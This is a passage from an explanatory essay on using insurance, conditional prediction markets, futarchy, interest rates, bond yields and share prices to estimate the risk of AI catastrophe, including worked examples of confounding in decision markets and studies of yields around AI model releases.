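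The report's main argument for planning early is based on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Deaths and damaged property accounted for about $56 billion of a total cost of roughly $150 billion in today's money. Fear caused much of the rest, and insurers added to the losses by withdrawing terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and halted construction. By the report's estimate, an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew in the same way.

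An observer could try to estimate the danger from the premiums in such a system, as from a bond's coupon. The premium for the lowest layer would be the most informative because competing insurers would set it, but it would mostly reflect everyday failures. In the middle layer, members of a mutual would negotiate their contributions among themselves. A legislature would set the charge for the top layer, which covers the losses closest to extinction.

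Courts could also make companies pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and one of the report's authors, wants courts to award larger punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the catastrophe the company risked. If a court found that an incident had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the company might owe $10 billion even though the actual damage was small. But a judge in a case like the Hugging Face break-in would need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and no market yet provides one.

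## Markets on what happens if a policy is adopted

A government considering a pause in AI training needs to estimate the chance of a disaster if it pauses and the chance if it doesn't. An ordinary contract on the disaster has a single price, which mixes the two. In a conditional market, trades stand only if a stated condition comes true, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Two such markets, one for each choice, would produce both estimates.

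### How the refunds work

Suppose the disaster is a partial catastrophe in which AI causes at least $100 billion in damage before 2031. The pair would work like this:

1. An exchange opens two markets on the damage. Trades in one stand only if the government starts a pause before 2028, and trades in the other stand only if it doesn't.
2. Traders buy and sell in both. In the pause market, someone might pay 14 cents for a "Yes" contract, and whoever takes the other side puts up 86 cents.
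3. At the start of 2028 the exchange checks whether a pause has begun. If none has, both traders get their stakes back and the pause market closes.
4. The other market stays open until 2031 and then settles like any ordinary contract on the damage.

If "Yes" in the pause market costs q, a buyer can expect to make:

expected gain = P(pause) × [P(damage | pause) × $1 − q]

The chance of a pause scales the buyer's expected profit or loss but doesn't change the break-even price, P(damage | pause). An unlikely condition still discourages trading, because most traders would tie up their money for a year or two and then get it back without interest.

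Robin Hanson, the George Mason University economist who proposed using such markets to make decisions, describes a neater version in *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk. He splits a dollar into two tickets, one worth $1 if the United States moves troops and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so a bank can sell the pair for $1 without risk. Traders then buy bets on war with tickets instead of cash. Someone who has spent a "move" ticket needs no refund if the troops don't move, because that ticket would have been worthless and they still hold the other one. The same dollar can therefore back bets in both markets.

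Where nobody runs such a pair, one can try to infer the two prices from ordinary markets. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) compared the Democrats' chance of winning with the chance that their candidate, Graham Platner, would drop out, and estimated that he lowered their chance by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The inference fails if the news that moved both markets also changed the party's prospects in some other way, so the post favors trading the conditional contracts directly.

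### Hanson's case for betting on policy

In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates the proposal to a post of 25 April 1996. He calls the general scheme "decision markets" and its use in government "futarchy". In his manifesto *Futarchy*, voters still choose the aims. Their representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure and the environment, and traders bet on what that measure will be with and without each proposed policy. A proposal becomes law when the prices clearly show that traders expect welfare to be higher with it.

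Hanson's (2007) longer argument, in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't gather information that somebody already has, that speculative markets are the best institution we know of for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has ended up rich and happy or poor and miserable. To support the second assumption, he cites betting markets that were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

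Those are good records, but the traders only had to forecast what would happen. A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would cause, and a conditional price can be a badly wrong estimate of that even when every trader's beliefs are correct.

### A pause that looks dangerous

Suppose a frightening AI incident has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the government pauses AI training 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, the government pauses 10% of the time. After an incident, the chance of a large loss is 30% without a pause and 20% with one. With no incident, it is 5% without a pause and 3% with one. The pause lowers the risk in both cases. Out of 10,000 possible futures:

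| What happens | Futures | Futures with a large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, then a pause | 1,600 | 320 |
| Incident, no pause | 400 | 120 |
| No incident, but a pause | 800 | 24 |
| No incident, no pause | 7,200 | 360 |

The government pauses in 2,400 futures, and 344 of those contain a large loss, so "Yes" in the pause market is worth 14.3 cents. It doesn't pause in the other 7,600, and 480 of those contain a large loss, so "Yes" in the no-pause market is worth 6.3 cents. Anyone who treated this difference as the effect of the policy would conclude that a pause more than doubles the risk.

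Both prices are correct conditional probabilities. But two-thirds of the pauses follow an incident, compared with about 5% of the decisions not to pause, so the pause market is mostly a bet on the aftermath of incidents. To find what the pause does, an analyst has to apply each choice to the same mixture of futures:

risk if the government always pauses = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 3% = 6.4%

risk if it never pauses = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

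The pause cuts the risk by more than a third. Statisticians write P(loss | pause) for the chance of a loss among futures where a pause happens, and P(loss | do(pause)) for the chance of a loss if someone imposes a pause regardless of circumstances. The market gives the first probability, but a government needs the second.

### Dynomight and Hanson

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy in 2015. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight brought it to more people, and in 2022 applied it in *Prediction market does not imply causation* to an actual play-money market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The chance was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and an implied 5.4% if it didn't. The gap is probably there because a no-fly zone could lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's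 leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might also send tanks. Similarly, a sudden pause on AI training might suggest to traders that officials had seen something alarming.

Hanson accepts that a decision needs causal estimates and that conditional prices can differ from them. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that they differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices lack, and that the difference is seldom large enough to reverse the advice. The second claim is hard to accept for a pause on AI, because governments would be most likely to pause in response to an incident, and the incident itself predicts losses.

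A government might instead promise to follow the prices automatically, so that its private information no longer matters. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that this fails too, with an example involving two coins. One lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bid on contracts for both coins, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price. The organiser pays $1 per contract if that coin lands heads and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

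The ordinary coin is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for the trick coin if other people may find out which kind it is. If they learn that it always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organiser will flip it and its backers will win. If they learn that it always lands tails, they will bid down its price, the organiser won't flip it and its backers will get their money back.

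Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the trick coin's nature 24 hours before the close. The traders had bid it far above the ordinary coin, though the prices were right by the end. Dynomight then designed a version in which they could be wrong to the last. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, settles the bets at once on a 1, and reveals the trick coin's nature on a 2. Settlement and revelation are then equally likely to come first. If the trick coin stays ahead until one of them happens, its fair price is the chance of winning divided by the chance that the bet stands:

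(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.59 / 0.795 ≈ 74 cents

The worse coin leads by 74 cents to 60, and the organiser may flip it at any moment.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that these prices would be badly biased and that following them would be a mistake. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He advises against deciding in that order.

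In a comment under Dynomight's post, Nate Soares objected to the coin example on other grounds, arguing that traders who push a coin into the lead themselves can't take its lead as a sign that somebody else has discovered something, so they should bid only what they think the coin is worth. Dynomight granted this for a trader who knows their bid is the last, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second. The random deadline also weakens Soares's point. The revelation may come before the flip, so a trader who puts the trick coin in front at 61 cents still expects to profit.

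Dynomight also proves that no other payout formula can fix a single market of this kind. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the bets stand, but disagree about how the coin would have landed in the cases where the organiser refunds the bets. They expect the same payout under any formula, so they will pay the same price despite their disagreement. One reader replied that the market on the other option covers the missing cases, so comparing the two prices might still identify the better option. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but the coin example shows that it isn't guaranteed.

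### Deciding on time and letting insiders trade

In the pause example, Hanson's remedy of deciding as soon as the prices are available works well, because the pause looks safer in every case. If the government has to choose before anyone knows whether there will be an incident, "Yes" is worth 6.4 cents with a pause and 10 cents without one. If it chooses after a public incident, the prices are 20 and 30 cents, and in a quiet year they are 3 and 5 cents.

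Governments rarely know in advance when they will want to decide, so Hanson would add a third option, to wait. Traders would then price an immediate pause, a promise not to pause, and a later decision. In the example, these prices are 6.4, 10 and 8.2 cents. The government would have to repeat this at every date when it might act, and finding enough traders would be hard. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that traders have to coordinate on what to trade and when, so most possible markets attract nobody. Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, paid for by a patron, that always offers to trade.

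Officials or AI companies may also know about an incident that is secret from the public. Hanson would let them trade so that prices reflect what they know. An official who knew of a secret incident could profit by buying "Yes" in both markets until the prices reached about 20 and 30 cents. The official might also want a pause for other reasons, and trade to make it look safe. Hanson argues in his slides that such motives do no harm if other traders know how strong they are, because those traders can allow for them. He concedes that hidden motives mixed with real information make prices less accurate.

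An expert with no stake in the policy can also have a reason to mislead. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the only forecast they improved was for A, who wasn't hired. If the expert instead pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving the forecast for A.

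*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies fail even when the prices make the decision and every trader is rational. Its main example is a proposed half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. Each trader has some information about the economy. If traders expect the market to approve such a waste only when times are good, contracts that depend on approval become more valuable, and the bull gets built. A useful bailout can be rejected because approval would suggest that a crisis is coming. A pause on AI could be rejected for the same reason.

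This could happen, but there is little evidence that it does. The essay relies on a market at Ford in which employees bet on whether customers would like new car features. The bets were meant to count only if Ford tested the feature. Features with low market prices did much worse than those prices implied, which the essay attributes to traders assuming that any feature worth testing must have some merit. But Ford later told the researchers that it had not shown some of the features to customers and might have cancelled those bets, in which case they were not losses.

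### Leaving some decisions to chance

The most reliable fix is to make some decisions at random. In a 2022 post, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the government chooses freely, with the prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides the policy. The coin toss doesn't depend on incidents, so traders would price "Yes" at 6.4 cents with a pause and 10 cents without one.

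Hanson prefers the less disruptive option of randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the government would otherwise have made. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the example suggests they would. If the government cancels one in 20 of its planned pauses and the markets settle as before, the prices are 14.3 and 6.6 cents, almost the same as the misleading originals. A special market in which bets stand only if a planned pause is randomly cancelled would price "Yes" at 21.7 cents. This price can be fairly compared with 14.3 cents because both apply to futures in which the government wanted to pause. But those bets would stand only 1.2% of the time.

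Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts can be every expert's best strategy only if the decision-maker chooses with some randomness, so that every available action, even the worst, has some chance of being taken. The rewards for forecasts about an action must also grow as that action becomes less likely. If the government would take an action only 1% of the time, it has to multiply the payments for those forecasts by 100 when it does take it. The organiser's potential loss grows without limit as the chance shrinks. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that, without randomness, an honest expert can be rewarded only for the value of the option they recommend.

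The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that experts care only about their payments. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* shows how much this assumption matters, using the example of a bad contractor bidding for government work. Bets stand only in the 1% of cases where a coin flip picks the winner. In the other 99%, officials choose the bidder with the higher price 80% of the time. By propping up its own price, the contractor gets the work in 79.2% of cases and puts its stake at risk in only 0.5%. It could stake up to 158 times the value of the work before it expected to lose money. An AI company could make the same calculation about propping up a price to prevent a pause.

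Larger stakes would make this manipulation more expensive. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* includes a proposal to run 1,000 markets on different questions and announce that all but one, chosen at random, will end in refunds. Traders could then use the same money in every market and so afford to bet heavily against a manipulator. The government would still have to decide the selected question at random. Dynomight, who recommends randomising in general, hoped that NATO would not try it on the no-fly zone, and few people would want to decide at random whether a dangerous AI system finishes training.

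### Policies that trade losses for extinction

Even a market that measured a policy's causal effects perfectly could not pay anyone after extinction. Traders will therefore price a large loss as if only futures with survivors were possible.

Suppose a government is considering whether to move all advanced AI work into one secret state laboratory, and that traders share these beliefs about what the move would cause:

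| Outcome | Leave the work with companies | Move it to one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 6% |
| Large loss, with survivors | 10% | 3% |
| Neither | 88% | 91% |
| Price of "Yes" on a large loss | 10.2 cents | 3.2 cents |

Each price is the chance of a large loss divided by the chance that anyone survives, which gives 10/98 without the laboratory and 3/94 with it. These prices make the laboratory look much safer, even though it triples the chance of extinction. A policy that turned every large loss into extinction would have a price of zero and look perfectly safe.

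The ranking would still be useful if the measures that prevent large losses also prevent extinction. That may be true of a pause, but it needs a separate argument, because the prices contain no evidence either way.

Metaculus's questions on extinction after AGI and after a population collapse are also conditional, but on events rather than policies, and neither compares adopting a policy with not adopting it.

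### Betting on a moratorium

In a 2026 online discussion, one participant suggested that people who fear AI should buy "Yes" on policies that might keep them alive, such as a US moratorium on data centres before 2030, a meaningful agreement between the United States and China, or a federal AI safety law. They would lose money if the policy failed, but they would expect to have little time to enjoy it anyway, and if the policy passed they would win money and expect to live longer. The closest real market the participant could find was on a moratorium anywhere in the United States.

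Suppose a buyer gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing. They think they have a 90% chance of surviving to spend their money if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. That gives them a 54% chance of spending a dollar of savings (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) and a 9% chance of spending the winnings from a "Yes" contract that pays $1. They should therefore pay at most 0.09 / 0.54, or 16.7 cents, for the contract. Someone who also gives the moratorium a 10% chance but sees no danger from AI will sell at any price above 10 cents, so the two can trade. The exchange holds both stakes, which removes the risk of default that was a problem in Vasco Grilo's prepaid bet.

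However, the price is hard to interpret. A trader who pays 16.7 cents may be frightened of AI, or may think that a moratorium has a 16.7% chance. Another participant pointed out that a bet showing someone's fear of AI also makes the price a worse forecast of the moratorium. Even if the buyer separately gave an honest forecast of 10%, one could infer from the price only that they think survival is 1.8 times as likely with a moratorium as without. Someone who expected to survive 18% of the time with one and 10% without would also pay 16.7 cents.

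It isn't clear that a worried person should want "Yes". One respondent argued that money is most useful when decent policies pass or narrowly fail, because there is still work to pay for. Excellent policy would end the danger, and money couldn't help if nothing came close to passing. The proposer had instead been thinking of money to live on, but even that might matter little if good policy led to safe superintelligence and made most goods abundant.

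A $100 bet on a moratorium pays the other side $100 if the moratorium fails, which gives them a small reason to block it. The exchange also holds the money until settlement, so the bettor can't spend it on campaigning for the moratorium. Greg Colbourn took Grilo's bet mainly to fund such campaigning.

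## What interest rates, savings and share prices say about catastrophe

People who fear extinction can act on that fear through how much they save, how much they borrow and which shares they own, without waiting for an exchange to list a contract. Someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save for old age and more reason to borrow. They benefit by spending the money beforehand, so nobody has to settle a bet afterwards. If enough people behaved this way, interest rates would rise across the economy, and an observer could look for signs of the fear in those rates.

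### How fear of the end raises interest rates

Suppose a saver can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r, meaning the rate above inflation. A standard formula gives the rate at which they are indifferent:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, after which the repayment is worthless.
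- g is the yearly growth in what people consume, and γ (gamma) measures how fast extra wealth loses value. If γ is 1, someone who becomes 1% richer values another dollar about 1% less. If γ is 2, they value it about 2% less.

With impatience at 1%, growth at 1% and γ at 1, the interest rate is 2%. If everyone came to believe that extinction had a 2% chance of happening each year, people would want to lend less and borrow more at that rate. Borrowers would compete for the smaller pool of savings until the rate reached about 4%, because lenders would need a repayment about 2% larger to make up for the 2% chance of not being alive to use it.

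A p(doom) without a date can't be turned into an interest rate, because lenders want compensation for each year of risk. With the same impatience and growth, and the risk spread evenly over a decade, the formula in its exact form gives:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Equivalent yearly chance | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
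| 50% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 28.4% |

The market interest rate should therefore depend on how long people expect the world to last. The same rate determined whether the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet was better than an ordinary loan.

### What growth forecasts do to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates to forecast the arrival of advanced AI. They consider AI that wipes out humanity and AI that raises economic growth above 30% a year. People who expect either outcome soon have less reason to save, which raises real rates. With impatience at 1% a year and γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, at 1, growth of 30% would put the real rate at 31%.

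To measure real rates, they used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, with records starting in 1985 for Britain and in the 1990s for the United States, Canada and Australia. They added similar bonds from ten other countries. For a larger sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields. They also adjusted for the risk of government default where they had the data.

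When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point depending on the data and the period. Growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The 2023 draft includes an unfinished test, based on news about patents, that was meant to show that growth expectations cause the rise in rates.

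None of these regressions tests the extinction term. Chow and colleagues support it with theory and other researchers' studies of saving. The growth term is also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps creating new goods worth buying, extra money may stay just as useful to people as they get richer, in which case growth would not raise rates, though the prospect of extinction still would.

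In the post that began the project, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They thought either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The ten-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026), and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) put it slightly higher four days later. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from the real rate rather than from expected inflation.

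A rate of about 3% is consistent with very different expectations. Here impatience is 1% and γ is 1 throughout:

| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of extinction within ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | about 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | about 3% |
| 0% | 2% | 18% | about 3% |

Interest rates rise if investors expect either fast growth or extinction, so even a rate of 10% would not show which one they expected. Ordinary economic growth is enough to explain the first row.

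The current yield suggests a rough upper limit on the extinction risk that investors expect. If they were perfectly patient and expected no growth, extinction risk would have to account for the whole 2.95% yield, or about a 25% chance within ten years. The limit isn't strict, because the formula leaves out uncertainty. People who fear becoming poor save more, which lowers rates and could hide some fear of extinction. But it is hard to believe that most of the money in the bond market belongs to people who share Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70% within three years, or about 33% a year.

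AI can also raise interest rates without making anyone fear catastrophe. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over five years. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), each household's share of the work done by AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth, which raises interest rates substantially before then.

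A later model by Maresca gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate could fall to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. AI may enrich owners of risky assets while leaving those who rely on safe bonds worse off. If so, a low rate would not show that investors expect little from AI either.

### Saving in fear of war or early death

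The extinction term depends on people saving less when they doubt they will live to spend the money. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod looked for this behaviour during the Cold War by comparing US private saving over time with the perceived threat of nuclear war. The effect was large and statistically significant, though Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) describes the method, which added several alternative measures of the threat to a standard equation for predicting saving.

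Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* used Gallup surveys to compare 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That is a very large effect for a small change in opinion. Slemrod controlled for other known influences on saving, but with only 20 countries, the result could easily reflect some other difference between countries where fear of war was more common and those where it was less so.

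Individual answers point the same way. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after controls for demographic, economic and psychological differences. (The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues gets the direction of the American results wrong, and reports that fear went with higher saving.)

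Studies of early death can come closer to showing cause and effect, because a new treatment or a medical test changes how long people expect to live. Chow and colleagues review several:

- When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education.
- In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in crops and livestock.
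- People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These results make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how much extinction risk would add to interest rates. Someone who expects to die young may still save for their children, but extinction would kill the children too, so expecting it might reduce saving by more. On the other hand, a patient with a diagnosis has far better evidence of the danger than a saver who has read an alarming forecast about AI.

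### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors revise their view of the future when a powerful new model appears, bond yields should move. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, partly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

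Under Chow and colleagues' theory, bond yields should rise if an AI release makes either explosive growth or extinction look more likely. Instead, yields fell after releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured yields around those dates. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the real fall was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.04, after allowing for the number of bonds tested), but over the full 30 days on either side it was not (p = 0.13). A second test, which shifted the yield data forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker results for both periods.

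They then sorted the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around releases in the first group, which makes it more likely that AI news caused the fall.

In the paper's simplest model, the average release would have lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. For their estimate to fall that far, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about one in four over a decade. It seems unlikely that investors were that worried (or that hopeful) and that each impressive new model then calmed them down.

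Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether extinction could be the only explanation, by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds that come due on the same day. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for bonds of nine years and longer, so investors must have revised some other belief as well.

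Yields could have fallen without investors becoming gloomier about growth or calmer about extinction. AI may enrich people who save most of their gains and put some of them into safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron also doubt that the falls mean lower growth expectations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), they suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

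The falls make the overall rise in rates harder to attribute to AI, whatever their cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied estimates of the long-run real rate, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Changes in those estimates around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. They followed the earlier studies in choosing AI dates, so their result is only partly independent of theirs.

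### AI shares as insurance against displacement

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make AI companies' shares worthless, while a successful AI might enrich private companies or prompt a government to seize the profits. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. If γ is above 1, interest rates rise by more than growth does, and average share prices could fall on news of faster growth.

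People may nevertheless pay a high price for AI shares because they fear AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a household that might lose its income to a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI's productivity. The main example works like this:

1. A singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but halves the household's share of it. The household is left with 25% less to spend.
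2. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and dividends from other companies rise to 1.2 times theirs.
3. Because the household is poorer and γ is 4, it values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before.

AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs the money, so it will pay extra for them, as it would for fire insurance. The buyer of a catastrophe bond, by contrast, agrees to lose money if disaster strikes. Stakes in private AI companies would protect the household better, but it can't buy them.

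Chen measures the effect with the price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend. If there were no chance of a singularity, the model would give about 9.5 for both kinds of share. Otherwise:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Singularities that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
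| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | None | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 0.5% yearly chance, AI shares cost 40% more per dollar of dividends than other shares. The premium shrinks if some singularities kill everyone, because insurance is useless when nobody is left to collect. Expensive AI shares are therefore evidence that investors fear a future in which people survive but lose their livelihoods, not that they expect extinction. In the last two rows, AI shares are 1.7 times as expensive as other shares whether the yearly chance of extinction is zero or 0.2%, so an observer could learn little about extinction from the premium.

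The numbers depend heavily on the assumed size of the household's loss, and they don't establish that fear of displacement explains today's prices. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but both indexes contain AI companies, and part of the gap comes from rising profits. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from a short outline, and the preface lists errors that remain. The most serious error concerns whether households would try to block AI, and it doesn't affect the share prices above.

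### Why the believers may not move the market

Interest rates can reflect fear of extinction only if frightened people control a lot of money. Roughly, each person's belief affects rates in proportion to their savings. If the owners of 1% of all savings put extinction at 20% a year and everyone else put it at zero, the real rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. That would be too small to notice beside a one-point rise that economists can't explain. Even a rich and confident group's hopes for growth may not show up in rates. On a Mercatus Center podcast in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates.

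A small group could have more influence by speculating. An investor who expects fear to spread can borrow a bond, sell it, and buy it back after its price falls. If the ten-year real yield rose by one percentage point, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years would fall by about 9%. This works better than reselling a contract on extinction, which needs a final buyer who doesn't realise that the contract can never pay out. The short seller only needs a frightened bondholder, who values the bond less and will sell it at a lower price.

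The speculator still has to wait for other people to become frightened. If that takes 20 years, a 9% gain comes to less than half a percent a year, before subtracting the cost of borrowing the bond and posting collateral. Speculating with borrowed money would increase the gain, but a temporary fall in yields could wipe out the speculator's capital first, and yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. Few fund managers could keep their clients while holding a losing position for that long.

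Waiting is less of a problem for someone who expects catastrophe within three years, but they need other investors to become alarmed while there is still time to spend the profit. Few large investors seem to expect catastrophe that soon.

Despite these objections, moderate interest rates are decent evidence that most savers are not acting as if the world will soon end, because rates depend on everybody's saving. They are much weaker evidence that the danger is small, since most savers have probably never tried to estimate it, and the few who have can't easily shift rates to match their estimates.

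### What one person's finances would reveal

Someone who fears extinction can act on that fear even if market prices don't reflect it. They can take out a long fixed-rate loan, repay it as slowly as the lender allows, pay less into a pension and spend the money now. If they are wrong, they will be poorer in old age, a risk they don't take by just stating a p(doom).

The formula's assumptions also imply that someone living entirely off their savings, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, should spend about 1% of their wealth a year if they see no risk of extinction, 3% if they put the risk at 2% a year, and 21% if they put it at 20%. The interest rate doesn't affect these figures. Real people also expect to grow old and die, so they would spend faster than this, but the differences are large enough that a strong belief should show up in a bank statement. Bryan Caplan's remark about doomers who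 don't borrow was a cruder version of this test.

An observer would learn most from a change in someone's saving habits. If a careful saver cancels their pension contributions soon after becoming worried about AI, impatience is an unlikely explanation, because they were patient before. But they may have fallen ill, or they may be giving the money to a campaign, as Greg Colbourn did with Vasco Grilo's €10,000. They may also expect AI to make everyone rich rather than cause a catastrophe, and interest rates are ambiguous in the same way.

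What people do with the rest of their wealth might show whether they have stopped saving because they expect abundance or because they expect extinction. Chow and colleagues note that land could become far more valuable if AI replaces human labour but can't replace land. Someone who expects abundance therefore has good reason to keep a building plot, while someone who expects extinction would do better to sell it and spend the money.

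## Rewarding forecasts that can never be checked

Cancelling a pension may show that someone fears AI catastrophe, but it doesn't show how probable they think it is. To get a probability without waiting to see whether humanity survives, a questioner can pay forecasters according to how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of doing this.

A questioner who scores forecasters by comparing their answers with one another can pay them within weeks, before a catastrophe could kill them or make money worthless. But each forecaster then earns money by predicting the others' answers, which produces a useful estimate only if the others are trying to be right.

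### Predicting another team's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method that works like this:

1. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same thing, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.
3. The organiser finds each team's median forecast.
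4. Each forecaster earns more the closer they came to the other team's median.

One simple payment rule is the Brier formula with the other team's median, m, in place of the outcome:

payment = $1 − (f − m)²

If the other team's median is 2%, a forecaster who reports 2% earns the full dollar, one who reports 20% earns 96.8 cents, and one who reports 50% earns 77 cents. Forecasters don't know the median, so they do best by reporting the average of the values they think it might take. The rule barely penalizes errors when probabilities are low, which is where much of the argument about extinction takes place. Someone who reports 3% when the median is 0.4% loses less than a tenth of a cent, so a sponsor who cares about that difference would have to raise the stakes or use a formula based on ratios.

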